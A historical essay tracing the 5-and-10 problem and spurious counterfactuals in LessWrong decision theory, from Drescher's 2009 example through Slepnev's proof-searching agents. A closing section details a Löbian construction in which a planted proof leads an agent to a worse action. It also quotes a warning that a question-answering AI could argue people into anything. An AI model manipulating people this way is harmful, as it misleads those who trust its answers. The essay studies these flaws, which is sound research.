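# The origins of the 5-and-10 problem in LessWrong decision theory

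## The puzzle before the proofs: Drescher's example and the 2009 debate

The 5-and-10 problem is a puzzle in decision theory about how an agent can reason about actions it will not take. In the simplest version, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It wants as much money as it can get, and it knows this about itself. It looks at the $5 first, reasons, "I maximise money, so if I take the $5, it must be the better choice," and takes the $5.

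The conclusion is absurd, but the faulty step is hard to identify. A money-maximiser takes a bill only when nothing better is on offer, so someone who watched a reliable one pick up the $5 would have good reason to suspect that the $10 was counterfeit. The agent's belief about maximisers is correct, but it applies that belief at the wrong time, while still making the choice that ought to make it a maximiser. The puzzle took shape in August 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence, where a few contributors were trying to work out how a program that can read its own code should make decisions.

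### Programs that know their own code

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code and a string of data that holds its memories and observations, and it must choose an output. Running the source code to find the output doesn't help, because the algorithm is already doing that. We write A() for the agent program, which returns an action, and U() for the world program, which calls the agent and returns a utility, a number for how good the outcome is. In the example with the two bills, U() returns 5 or 10, depending on which bill A() chooses.

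A() is deterministic, so it has exactly one output. Suppose it returns $10. Then "A() returns $5" is false in the same way that "2 + 2 = 5" is false, and it could be true only if A() were a different program. To compare its options, the agent still has to work out what would happen if it took the $5. Soares and Fallenstein, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call counterfactuals with logically impossible premises "counterpossibles" and argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs an account of them.

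Newcomb's problem is the original reason people wanted such agents. A very reliable predictor, whom LessWrong writers call Omega, sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other, box B, holds $1 million if Omega predicted that the agent would take box B alone, and nothing if Omega predicted that the agent would take both. By the time the agent chooses, the contents are fixed, so taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more than taking box B alone. Yet the agents who take only box B leave with $1 million, and those who take both leave with $1,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that the same pattern holds in a variant with transparent boxes, but still considers taking both rational there. An agent following causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it causes, also takes both boxes.

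The LessWrong contributors thought that an agent should want the million. If Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent's program, then U() calls A() twice, once to fill the box and once to hand over the money, and both calls must return the same thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) built a theory on this point. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent should choose "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation" it implements, wherever that computation runs. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to work out 123 × 456. An observer can know the full physical state of both and still be unsure what they will display. Once the observer sees 56,088 on the Mars calculator, they know what the Venus calculator shows. Both displays depend on the result of the multiplication, and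 Yudkowsky represents such results separately in the agent's model of the world. Omega's prediction and the agent's act then both depend on what the agent's computation returns, so a TDT agent takes only box B.

Dai's rival proposal, updateless decision theory (UDT), has the agent choose whichever output of its own program has the best logical consequences. The agent evaluates whole strategies, which map inputs to outputs, and does not discard possible worlds as it makes observations. Comparing the two theories in the thread under *Ingredients*, Dai explained that for each strategy T, a UDT agent takes "my program is equivalent to strategy T" as a provisional axiom and recomputes what follows. This is awkward in ordinary logic because the axiom is false for every T but one.

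In formal logic, "if P then Q" is usually read as a material implication, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. It is therefore true whenever P is false. For an agent that takes the $10, "if A() returns $5, then U() returns a million" is true, and so is the same sentence with zero in place of the million. Once a system has proved that P is false, it can prove "if P then Q" for any Q. Someone who says "if I took the $5, I would have $5" is making a stronger claim about how the money depends on the choice.

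A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is sound if every theorem is true. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is sound and can express claims about what a program returns. Soundness rules out false theorems but not empty truths, so a sound system may still prove the sentence about the million.

### Drescher's A6 and A7

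Gary Drescher, author of the book *Good and Real*, raised a different worry in a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He suspected that TDT assumed its own conclusion in Newcomb's problem, because it stipulates that changing one instance of the computation changes the others too. While sketching an alternative, he described an agent that knows some facts about the universe and itself, draws inferences from them, and selects the action that implies the most preferred set of facts. Its possible actions are A1 to An, and the value of each is its number.

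The agent first considers A7 and correctly values it at 7. Then it turns to A6. Laid out in steps, its reasoning runs:

1. A7 is worth 7.
2. I never take an action when a more valuable one is available.
3. Suppose I take A6.
4. Then A6 is worth at least 7.

But the agent also knows that A6 is worth 6. Drescher points out that the inference is sound; the supposition conflicts with what the agent already knows.

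To avoid the contradiction, the agent must set some fact aside while it supposes A6, and the result depends on which one. If it sets aside the fact that A6 is worth 6, it concludes that A6 is worth at least 7. If it instead sets aside the fact that it is a maximiser, it gets the right value, 6, without contradiction. Drescher took this to be the general problem of counterfactual inference, which is how to decide which facts to hold fixed and which to vary to fit the supposition. On this view, decision theories differ in which facts they hold fixed. Causal decision theory holds fixed the physical laws and the past and present state of the universe, except the state of the agent's own decision-making. Drescher gets evidential decision theory, which treats an act as news about the world, by leaving the rule for what to hold fixed unspecified. An agent that also holds facts about the future fixed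 gets what Drescher jokingly called Fatalist Decision Theory, in which choice is futile.

Drescher's own proposal, Metacircular Decision Theory, lets the agent choose which facts to omit. The agent picks the omissions that lead to the best outcome, then repeats the process until the choice stops changing. Drescher later edited the comment to add that the agent must also check that the winning action is consistent with everything it knows, since otherwise "the A6 choice could remain stable". This edit is closer to the later problem than the example is. In the example, the danger is that the agent assigns A6 a wrong value while deciding, whereas the edit allows for an agent that settles on A6 and has no step in its procedure that would change the choice.

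The agent can also use the contradiction legitimately. If it derives an absurdity from "I take A6", it can conclude, by proof by contradiction, that it does not take A6, which is true if it really is a maximiser. But it can then validly derive "if I take A6, I get u" for every number u, not just the original bad valuation, because a material implication is true whenever its premise is false.

A commenter in the follow-up discussion wondered whether relevance logic had already dealt with this problem. In relevance logics, the premise of an implication must be relevant to its conclusion, so a contradiction does not imply everything. This would prevent the agent from deriving arbitrary values, but it would not obviously stop Drescher's agent from reaching step 4, because that derivation uses all its premises.

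### Cutting the decision off from its causes

Yudkowsky had answered by 20 August in a separate post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). In Yudkowsky's view, the A6 inference is the reason TDT rests on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causality. Pearl represents a situation as a graph in which each node is a variable and arrows run from causes to effects. An equation gives each node's value from the values of its direct causes plus some background noise. To ask what would happen if a node had some value, the reasoner deletes that node's equation and sets the value by hand. This changes the node's effects but not its former causes.

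TDT performs this surgery on the node that stands for the output of the agent's computation. It then picks the action A with the highest expected utility, the sum over outcomes O of

Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O),

with the probability taken given the rest of the universe. One reader asked whether the boxed arrow was a material implication. Another answered that it was a counterfactual: if A were true, O would be true. A great deal hangs on that little box, because a false premise does not make a counterfactual true for free.

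Applied to Drescher's agent, the surgery removes step 2, "I chose A6, so A6 must have been worth more", because it cuts the connection from a choice back to the reasons for it. The effects of the choice stay in place, and for A6 they are worth 6. Yudkowsky still accepted the backward inference as good evidence in other settings. An agent that chose, had amnesia, and then heard from a trustworthy source that it had chosen A6 would rightly conclude that it had calculated a higher expected utility for A6. Yudkowsky compared this with the Kennedy assassination. A person who learns that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy concludes that someone else did, but can consistently believe that if Oswald had not fired, nobody would have. Deliberation needs the second kind of reasoning, because an agent weighing its options is imagining a change rather than learning a fact.

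I find nothing in the thread that overturns this as a treatment of the example, and Drescher accepted it.

Drescher agreed that TDT does not make the A6 mistake and called the example "just a simple illustration" of the need to say what a counterfactual holds fixed. But TDT's solution requires a graph on which to perform surgery, and Yudkowsky conceded that TDT had no general method for drawing one that includes the unknown results of computations, let alone computations that reason about each other.

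### "Return A6"

Dai thought the graph was unnecessary. In the discussion under *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Dai wrote Drescher's example as a two-line world program that calls the agent and then turns the chosen action into its value. To evaluate A6, the agent replaces the call to itself with "return A6" and computes the result, which is 6. It does the same for every other action, finds that An scores highest, and returns An. Dai wrote that the agent doesn't infer that A6 must be worth at least 7 because it "is simply not programmed to think that".

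This works because the agent writes A6 into the world program instead of supposing that "A() returns A6". An agent that still knows its real source code can find that the supposition contradicts it. Substitution creates a new program that really does produce A6, so the agent doesn't need a false premise.

Yudkowsky objected that the agent has to know where to make the substitution. In Newcomb's problem, it must recognise that its own output is connected to the money in box B, even though Omega may reach a prediction by abstract reasoning, without running a recognisable copy of the agent. An agent inside the universe also couldn't simulate everything except itself, because the computer it runs on exerts a gravitational pull on its surroundings, and that pull depends on transistors whose states the agent has not yet computed. Dai had already conceded part of this by noting that the solution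 assumes UDT's "mathematical intuition" performs the substitution. That component was a black box that was supposed to work out the logical consequences of each output.

Dai later returned to the argument after reading a paper by Pearl, and defended a bolder position. He argued that while predicting the consequences of A6, the agent *should* assume that A6 has the higher expected utility, because a similar agent facing the same decision would then choose A6 too. He considered the assumption harmless because the agent drops it after making the prediction, and a separate routine then evaluates the predicted outcome. Another commenter made the related suggestion that the agent model a version of itself that believes in A6, without adopting the belief. Yudkowsky replied that this requires an exact rule for which inferences the agent may take from the model, and that Pearl's method at least supplies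 one. Neither side had yet written down a complete agent that anyone could check for the error.

In another 2009 LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky described a related failure. A commenter had written that an agent which knew what it was going to do would just do it. Yudkowsky answered that an agent built that way is open to "Lob-type short circuits", alluding to Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs. If someone tells such an agent that it will shoot itself, it thanks them and does so. The prediction is correct, but only because the agent accepted it. One participant compared this to a calculator designed to display whatever it displays for 2 + 2, so that any number it shows is right. Unlike Drescher's agent, which gets a value wrong, the short-circuited agent gets nothing wrong, but its belief still gives it no reason to act.

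### How the puzzle got its name

Neither Drescher's comment nor the replies to it mention five- or ten-dollar bills. By December 2013 the name "5-and-10 problem" was established enough for Benja Fallenstein (2013) to write, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, that this is what the problem "is called". Fallenstein links to a comment in the *Ingredients* thread, almost certainly Drescher's. Other LessWrong writers also trace the problem to Drescher, and one notes that the dollar amounts came from somewhere else.

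The name now covers two different arguments. The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10*, last edited in March 2026, begins with the money-maximiser's reasoning and then gives a second version, sometimes called the "heavy ghost" problem. In this version, the algorithm searches statements of the form "if I do X, utility is y" for the highest y and does the corresponding X. It reasons that $10 is worth more than $5, so it will never choose the $5. "I choose the $5" is therefore false, and a false statement implies anything, including that the utility is enormous. So the algorithm chooses the $5. At least one LessWrong commenter objected to grouping different problems like this under one name and insisted that 5-and-10 meant only the money-maximiser's reasoning. The objection has some merit, although the second argument continues from the point where a proof by contradiction leaves the first.

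According to the wiki entry, whether a given algorithm is vulnerable depends on what it can deduce about itself. The heavy ghost story, as told, cannot happen in a sound system, because the algorithm proves that it will never choose the $5 and then chooses it. The money-maximiser story also involves a false belief, since an agent that takes the $5 was wrong to think that it maximised money. These two stories might lead a designer to hope that an agent with only true beliefs would be safe.

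In Fallenstein's version, the agent proves "if I take the $5, I get 5" and "if I take the $10, I get 1", so it takes the $5. Both statements are true, the second because the agent never takes the $10. Participants in the 2009 discussion could not settle whether a real program could arrive at those two proofs, because they had no program to examine until Vladimir Slepnev wrote one in 2010.

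## Slepnev's proof-searching agent and Nesov's repair, 2010 to 2011

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, first described his agent in an email to the decision-theory-workshop mailing list. He posted an expanded version on LessWrong on 12 August 2010 as *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. Slepnev claimed credit only for the formalisation. The underlying idea was Vladimir Nesov's "ambient control", which built on Dai's UDT and Yudkowsky's TDT.

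In Slepnev's setting, A() and U() are both deterministic, and A() can read the source code of both. The aim is to write A() so that U() returns as high a number as possible for many different world programs, without knowing in advance which one the agent will face.

### An agent that searches for proofs

The agent goes through every proof up to some maximum length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic and lists each theorem it finds of the form "A()=a implies U()=u". When the search ends, it returns the action paired with the largest u on the list. Slepnev suggested that it could return a random action or zero if the list is empty.

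For Newcomb's problem, let action 1 be taking box B alone and action 2 be taking both boxes. If A() returns 1, box B holds $1 million and the agent gets it, so "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" is provable. If A() returns 2, box B is empty and the agent gets only the $1,000 from the other box, so "A()=2 implies U()=1000" is provable. Both proofs are short and need only the code of U(). The agent finds them, compares the numbers, and takes box B alone.

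A commenter asked what this added to the simpler method of replacing each call to the agent with a constant and running the result, which is roughly what Dai had done with "return A6". "Admittedly, not much," Slepnev replied, but his agent would also detect when U() called a different program that provably returned the same value. Nesov gave the example of a world program that calls two programs, both written differently from the agent's own source code. If the agent can prove that both are equivalent to itself, it decides the same way as before. This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection that Dai's agent had to know where to make the substitution, because Slepnev's agent can find those places if the equivalence has a short enough proof.

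The agent never runs U() or itself during the search, so it always halts, even when U() is a game between two copies of it. Slepnev's guarantees cover only worlds that depend on what A() returns. If U() inspects the agent's source code or measures how long it thinks, it can be written to penalize any particular agent, so no A() can do well in every such world.

### Why false premises do no harm

The agent returns only one action, so every theorem on its list about the other action has a false premise and would be true with any number in it. Why, then, isn't the list full of nonsense?

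Slepnev's short answer is that the agent acts on the theorem with the largest u, which makes the theorem's premise true, so U() returns u if the system is sound. In Newcomb's problem, the list contains a theorem with a u of $1 million, so the largest u is at least that, and an agent can get that much only by taking box B alone.

The longer answer explains why the nonsense never gets onto the list. Suppose the search found both "A()=2 implies U()=0" and "A()=2 implies U()=1000". U() can't return both numbers, so the two theorems prove that A() does not return 2. A few more lines prove "A()=2 implies U()=u" for any u, including 10^100. That number goes to the top of the list, so the agent returns 2, which the system has proved it won't do. The agent's run is a finite computation, so Peano arithmetic can also check it step by step and prove that A() does return 2. Peano arithmetic would then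 be inconsistent. If it is consistent, the search can't find the second theorem in time for the agent to exploit it.

Slepnev's agent would behave like the algorithm in the "heavy ghost" story if it had the opportunity. The fact that it would do so protects it, because the opportunity can't arise in a consistent system.

The argument needs a consistent system and a generous limit on proof length. Peano arithmetic does prove that the agent won't take both boxes, since one can write out the agent's entire search and its result as a proof. That proof is longer than the limit, so the agent never reaches it. A proof just inside the limit could still cause trouble, because the extra lines that lead to 10^100 would not fit. The limit must also be long enough for the natural proofs, which follow the code of U() from an action to its payoff. Otherwise the search could find a misleading value for an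 action and miss the natural value that would conflict with it.

One reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* wondered why the agent couldn't go through this argument itself, conclude that it will take box B alone, and so prove that it won't take both. The reader then realized that the agent must assume its formal system is consistent to rule out a further theorem saying that taking both boxes yields even more. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

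Another reader tried to write the whole problem as a set of axioms. One axiom was that the agent is a maximiser, meaning that if one action implies more utility than another, the agent doesn't take the second. A reply derived a contradiction. The two Newcomb theorems and this axiom imply that the agent doesn't take both boxes, so A()=2 is false. A false premise implies anything, so "A()=2 implies U()=1,000,000,000" follows. By the same axiom, the agent then doesn't take box B alone either, but it has no third action. Drescher's agent had the same belief about itself, which caused problems for it. Slepnev's agent does maximise, but its system has no axiom stating that it does.

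### A module that asserts only truths

The first warning came in a comment on the same post. If the search finds "A()=1 implies U()=5" and "A()=2 implies U()=1000", Slepnev's argument shows that the agent will take action 2 and get 1000, but not that it would have got 5 by taking action 1. The commenter doubted that the claim about action 1 had any clear meaning beyond the existence of the proof.

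To show how this could matter, the commenter replaced the proof search with a module that assigns probabilities to logical statements. The agent asks the module how likely each "A()=a implies U()=u" is and maximises expected utility. The commenter had once thought that a designer could grade such modules by how much probability they give to false statements. But take a world that pays 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and a module that is 99% confident of two statements:

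- "A()=1 implies U()=1"
- "A()=2 implies U()=5"

The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. The second statement is true because that is what happened, and the first is true because the agent didn't take action 1. The module is nearly perfect by the proposed test, even though it led the agent to get 995 less than it could have. One reply concluded that a module could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time", since true statements need not be provable.

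Slepnev's own agent does well in this world because "A()=1 implies U()=1000" has a short proof from the code of U(). The agent therefore puts that statement on its list whatever else the list contains, whereas the module can leave it out. The commenter thought the proof-searching agent was safe in general, and doubted that anyone could construct a world where it intuitively failed to optimise, unless the world was so complex that the natural proofs exceeded the length limit.

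The comment is probably Benja Fallenstein's. Fallenstein took part in the thread, and in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) Slepnev credits Fallenstein as the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT.

### The trouble with the limit

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, posted on 18 December 2011, Slepnev complained that the 2010 agent's length limit was "a magic constant" that nobody could derive from the world program, so someone has to pick a number and hope it is large enough.

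Without the limit, an agent can't wait for the search to end, so it needs a stopping rule, such as acting once it has a value for every action. It may then find a "silly" proof before the serious one. Slepnev wrote that if an agent in a deterministic universe takes one action, it is true that taking another would have made Santa appear. When the universe is computable, such facts are also provable. An agent that stops at one of them may reject the action it concerns, which makes the premise false and the silly theorem true.

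The following month, a commenter on *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* suggested that an agent could narrow down the utility of each action to an interval and act as soon as the intervals no longer overlapped. The post's author replied with an example based on Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent quickly proves that A() does not return 1. It can then prove that action 1 is worth exactly 0 and action 2 exactly 1000. These intervals don't overlap, so the agent takes both boxes, and every theorem it used is true, including the first.

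Slepnev thought the deeper problem was that nobody could say exactly what made a silly counterfactual different from a serious one. His new agent prevents the silly proofs from existing, without drawing that distinction.

### Playing chicken with the universe

The new agent has access to a halting oracle, an imagined device that answers whether any given program halts. To find out whether a formal system S proves a statement, the agent asks the oracle whether a program that searches S for a proof of it would ever stop. It therefore needs no length limit. The agent then works in three steps:

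1. If S proves "A() does not return a" for some action a, return a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a number u such that S proves "A()=a implies U()=u". If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is called the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Nesov recalled in the comments that he had worked it out explicitly around April 2011, as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Members of the mailing list were then discussing agents without oracles and looking for conditions under which an agent would prove the right statements about its actions. A few days before the December post, Slepnev sent the list a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the chicken rule gave a much cleaner result there. Slepnev confirmed this account.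 Benson-Tilsen (2014) credited Slepnev with a precise model for UDT when introducing the problem of spurious counterfactuals.

Slepnev uses two lemmas to prove that the agent takes only box B. The first is that S proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1000". As in 2010, both follow from the code of U() without examining the code of A(). However, S must be able to prove that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, since otherwise the two calls to A() might return different values.

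The second lemma is that S proves no other value for either action. Suppose S proved "A()=1 implies U()=42". By the first lemma, S also proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000". U() can't return both, so S proves that A() does not return 1. But then the agent returns 1 in step 1, and S has proved something false, which a sound system can't do. The same reasoning covers action 2. If S ruled out both actions, the agent would return whichever it checked first, and S would have proved a false statement about that action.

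If S is sound, therefore, step 1 never finds anything to act on. Step 2 finds 1,000,000 and 1000, the only values it can find, and step 3 returns action 1. Slepnev noted that the proof carries over easily to many other toy problems, including a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents.

Slepnev originally wrote that a second value would make S inconsistent, and a reader called Misha corrected this to unsound. In the 2010 argument consistency was enough, because Peano arithmetic could replay the agent's finite search and so derive a contradiction. The new agent consults an oracle, and S may have no way to prove what A() returns. S could then prove a false statement about the agent without also proving its negation. A consistent system can still prove falsehoods. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains so after adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent".

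S can't prove the second lemma, and it can't prove that A() returns 1. If it could, it would also prove that A() does not return 2, and the agent would return 2. Slepnev's proof therefore needs a stronger system that can prove that S is sound. Several readers found this confusing. One argued at length that the proof refuted itself before accepting that the system used to analyse the agent is separate from the one the agent uses.

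Another commenter was enthusiastic at first and thought the chicken rule had solved a long-standing problem by giving a consistent theory of what follows from each action. The commenter soon found it less interesting, because replacing A() in the world program with an equivalent program that S can't analyze would have much the same effect. But that requires finding every copy of A(), which is the hard part.

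The agent gives up at step 2 whenever S can't prove an exact value for some action, which can happen even in very simple cases. In the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), Slepnev had listed a problem in which action A pays $5 and action B pays $10, with an extra $1 in either case if anyone ever proves Peano arithmetic inconsistent. B is obviously better, but to prove that B pays exactly $10, Peano arithmetic would have to prove its own consistency. Slepnev said his 2010 algorithm couldn't handle the problem, and the oracle agent also gets stuck on it if S is Peano arithmetic. Nesov replied that the agent should accept looser conclusions, such as that A pays 5 or 6 and B pays 10 or 11.

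*Rational vs. real utilities* proposes an agent that searches for a fixed time for theorems of the form "A()=a implies U() is at least u" and takes the action with the highest u. If the proof system is sound, the agent receives at least that u, because taking the action makes the theorem's premise true. A silly theorem with a low minimum doesn't override one with a higher minimum. This agent needs neither an oracle nor the chicken rule, but its search again has an arbitrary time limit.

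### Shorter proofs and random actions

Readers of the December post proposed other ways to get rid of silly counterfactuals, and Slepnev said that the mailing list had already discussed them.

One proposal was to treat "P implies Q" as silly if its shortest proof goes through "not P" or through Q alone, so that one of those has a shorter proof than the implication itself. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by tampering with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on the order in which the agent listed its proofs, and nobody knew how to reason formally about that.

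He later showed that no tampering was necessary. Suppose a world pays 5 for one action and 10 for the other, but runs a long, pointless computation before paying the 10. The natural proof that the second action is better must work through that computation. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* constructs a spurious proof for the first action, and Slepnev points out there that this proof can ignore the computation and stay short. An agent that looks first at actions likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious proof first.

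A later LessWrong post, *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, describes a world that pays 5 for action 2. For action 1 it pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves "A()=1 implies U()=10". Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, action 1 ought to pay 10. Yet Peano arithmetic proves that it pays 0:

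1. Suppose A() returns 1. Then Peano arithmetic proves "A()=1 implies U()=10", since the agent takes action 1 only in that case.
2. Peano arithmetic can check that proof, so it also proves that A() returns 1, and hence that U() returns 10.
3. U() returns 10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency.
4. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and U() returns 0.

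The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. The proof-length test accepts the bad implication as genuine, because Peano arithmetic has no proof that A() does not return 1 and no proof that U() returns 0. A proof that A() does not return 1 would establish Peano arithmetic's consistency.

A reader of the December post also suggested counting a counterfactual as serious if its proof uses no facts about A(), as in Slepnev's first lemma. Slepnev answered that U() doesn't come divided into the agent and everything else, and the agent has to find the copies of itself inside it.

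The remaining proposal was to have the agent act at random with some very small probability. Every action would then be possible, so the system couldn't prove that the agent would never take a particular one. Slepnev objected that all copies of the agent would have to share the same random choice. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent normally takes both boxes, but one time in a thousand picks an action at random. If Omega's copy makes its own independent random choice, it chooses box B alone one time in two thousand, whatever the real agent does. On average, box B is then worth $500 and both boxes together are worth $1,500, so the agent takes both, as a causal decision theorist would.

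The reader who made the proposal replied that the agent needn't behave randomly. In its proofs, it could assume that each agent had a small chance of being replaced by a random one, and see what followed as that chance shrank to zero. Slepnev agreed that this solved Newcomb's problem if every copy was replaced together, but he thought that assumption was too strong and expected independent replacement to fail. When another commenter raised randomness again in March 2012, Slepnev answered that giving every copy the same random variable "amounts to explicitly pointing out all copies of the agent".

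## The self-fulfilling proof of March 2012

Slepnev, Nesov and Fallenstein had all described what would go wrong if an agent acted on a spurious proof, but none had produced a program that did so. Slepnev published one on 25 March 2012, after an argument over whether such a program could exist.

### A doubt and a reply

The argument took place under orthonormal's *Decision Theories* (2012), a LessWrong post about a tournament between programs that can read each other's source code. One of its candidate programs uses "naive decision theory". It tries to deduce a payoff for each of its possible outputs, then returns the output with the highest payoff. In a one-player game that pays $1 for output a and $10 for output b, it should return b. But orthonormal pointed out that another chain of deductions is just as consistent:

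1. The output is a.
2. If the output is a, the payoff is 1.
3. If the output is b, the payoff is 0.
4. So return a.

Line 3 follows from line 1 because line 3's premise is false, and line 4 makes line 1 true. orthonormal suspected that a rival programmer could exploit this by writing an opponent whose code led the program to the wrong deductions.

Nesov doubted this, because if the opponent's code made the natural deductions longer, it would seem to make the spurious ones longer too. orthonormal admitted to speculating, but thought a program might search for proofs much as a chess program searches for moves, following promising lines first, and that an opponent could plant a misleading line.

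Nesov then proposed a simpler case, in which the agent starts by checking any proof it is given and accepts the conclusion. He couldn't see how to write a harmful proof for this agent, because the proof would have to describe what the agent does on reading it, and so would have to contain itself and more. He thought some trick with self-reference might work. orthonormal agreed that the worry was speculative but still expected "room for malice if you leave the front door unlocked". Slepnev then found a working trick and posted it to the mailing list, and Nesov acknowledged in the thread that orthonormal had been right.

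### Löb's theorem

The trick relies on Löb's theorem. As *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem* states it, whenever a system such as Peano arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X.

According to Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if X is provable, then X" only for statements X that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because the implication only expresses trust in the system's own proofs. For example, Peano arithmetic has no proof of "2 = 1", so "if 2 = 1 is provable, then 2 = 1" is true. But proving that implication would amount to proving that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

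The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose the system proves "if X is provable, then X", and let K be a sentence equivalent to "if K is provable, then X". The system can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose K is provable. Then "if K is provable, then X" is provable too, since that is what K amounts to.
2. Anyone with a proof of K can check it, so "K is provable" is also provable. Together with step 1, this makes X provable.
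3. If X is provable, then X. So if K is provable, then X.
4. The last sentence of step 3 is K, so K now has a proof.
5. Since K is provable, X follows.

Löb's theorem applies only if the system proves "if X is provable, then X"; it is not enough for that implication to be true. *The Cartoon Guide* includes a puzzle based on this distinction. If the theorem is misread as a statement inside the system, "if X's provability implies X, then X", it implies that every statement without a proof is true, including 2 = 1. Slepnev therefore had to find a statement about an agent for which the system itself could prove the implication.

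### The construction

Slepnev's world pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. His agent takes a proof as input and checks whether it is a valid proof, for some action a and some number u, of the statement

"A()=a implies U()=u, and A()≠a implies U()≤u."

If the proof shows that a is the best action, the agent returns a. Otherwise the agent can choose in any way its designer likes.

Giving the agent one fixed proof runs into Nesov's difficulty, because a proof can't quote itself in full. Slepnev solved this by having the world run a program, Q, and give the agent whatever proof Q returns. The proof can then refer to Q's code, which is short, instead of quoting Q's output. Below, A() is the action the agent returns when it receives Q's output.

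Let X be the statement "A()=1 implies U()=5, and A()≠1 implies U()≤5". Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns it. X and Q refer to each other, which is possible through quining, the standard technique for giving a program access to its own source code.

At first sight X is false, since the world plainly pays 10 for action 2. But the second half of X is a material implication, and it is false only if the agent really does take another action and get more than 5. Slepnev's argument runs:

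1. Suppose X is provable.
2. Q tries every proof, so it eventually reaches a proof of X and returns it.
3. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid, and returns 1.
4. The world pays 5.
5. X is therefore true. Its first half holds because A() is 1 and U() is 5, and its second half holds because "A()≠1" is false.

Each step after the first only traces what short programs do, so the argument can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, it also proves X. The supposition in step 1 is therefore true, and Q finds the proof. The agent takes action 1 and gets 5 when it could have gotten 10.

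The proof is correct, the agent checks it correctly, and X is true. One commenter asked whether the system must be unsound to prove X, then withdrew the comment after noticing that the agent makes the second half of X true by taking action 1.

The construction works because the agent will act on any proof of X, and its action makes X true. This lets the system prove that X holds if X is provable, without assuming its own soundness. Usually, inferring X from "X is provable" requires trusting the system, and Löb's theorem shows that this trust can't be justified within the system itself. The amount of money doesn't matter. If action 1 paid 1 instead of 5, Q could search for the corresponding statement with 1 in it, and the agent would still take action 1.

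According to Nesov, Q is dangerous because it ignores the natural proofs and accepts only the spurious one, and because the agent acts on what Q returns. Löb's theorem guarantees that the search ends even though it rejects every natural proof. Nesov saw this as a warning about "Oracle AI", meaning AI that only answers questions. He wrote that "it can argue you into doing anything at all" if people take its answers seriously.

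Q is also very slow, since it lists proofs and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Slepnev asked whether a program could instead write the self-referential proof directly by following the steps of Löb's theorem. He had first tried to build Q that way and failed. In reply, the commenter gRR sketched a program whose output combines a proof that a valid output would make X true with a proof that the output is valid.

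### The same failure by accident

Nobody would install Q in an agent they wanted to do well. Slepnev worried more that a designer could build something similar by accident.

His example was a world that runs a long computation before it returns 10. The proof of X stays short in that world because it needs only the branch of U() that returns 5. The second half of X holds whatever the other branch contains.

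If a designer saves time by having the proof searcher start with the actions likely to have short proofs, the searcher will therefore look for an argument for action 1 first. During that part of the search, it does the same thing as Q.

In a final variation, Slepnev made the long branch return 0 instead of 10. Action 1 is now the better choice, and the agent may take it because of the same spurious proof, which still ignores the other branch. The agent's winnings alone would not show that its reasoning is flawed.

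### Which agents the proof fools

The agent that fails in Slepnev's example accepts a proof from a separate program. He wrote that the proof searchers in some of his previous posts were "well-behaved by construction", and the example doesn't apply to them. The 2010 agent, for instance, collects every theorem it can find up to its length limit, so nobody can give it one proof and withhold the rest.

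A later commenter argued that the new agent shouldn't count as UDT. UDT chooses among strategies by considering what would follow from each, whereas this agent accepts a proof in which only one option is possible. The commenter wrote that without counterfactuals, any choice is optimal because it was the only one. Slepnev had called the agent only "UDT-ish". But the objection assumes that someone can say what would follow from an action the agent won't take, which is what these programs were meant to formalise.

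orthonormal asked about an agent in between, which lists proofs itself in order of length and acts on the first one that shows some action to be best. Could someone write a world that puts a spurious proof first? And could a world fool an agent with a halting oracle? Slepnev didn't know.

gRR made several attempts at the first question. In the early ones, the world itself searched for a proof of X and adjusted its payments to suit. Slepnev objected that Löb's theorem didn't apply. The system has to prove "if X is provable, then X", but this agent might find a proof about another action first and act on that. Q avoids the problem because it never stops for any statement except X.

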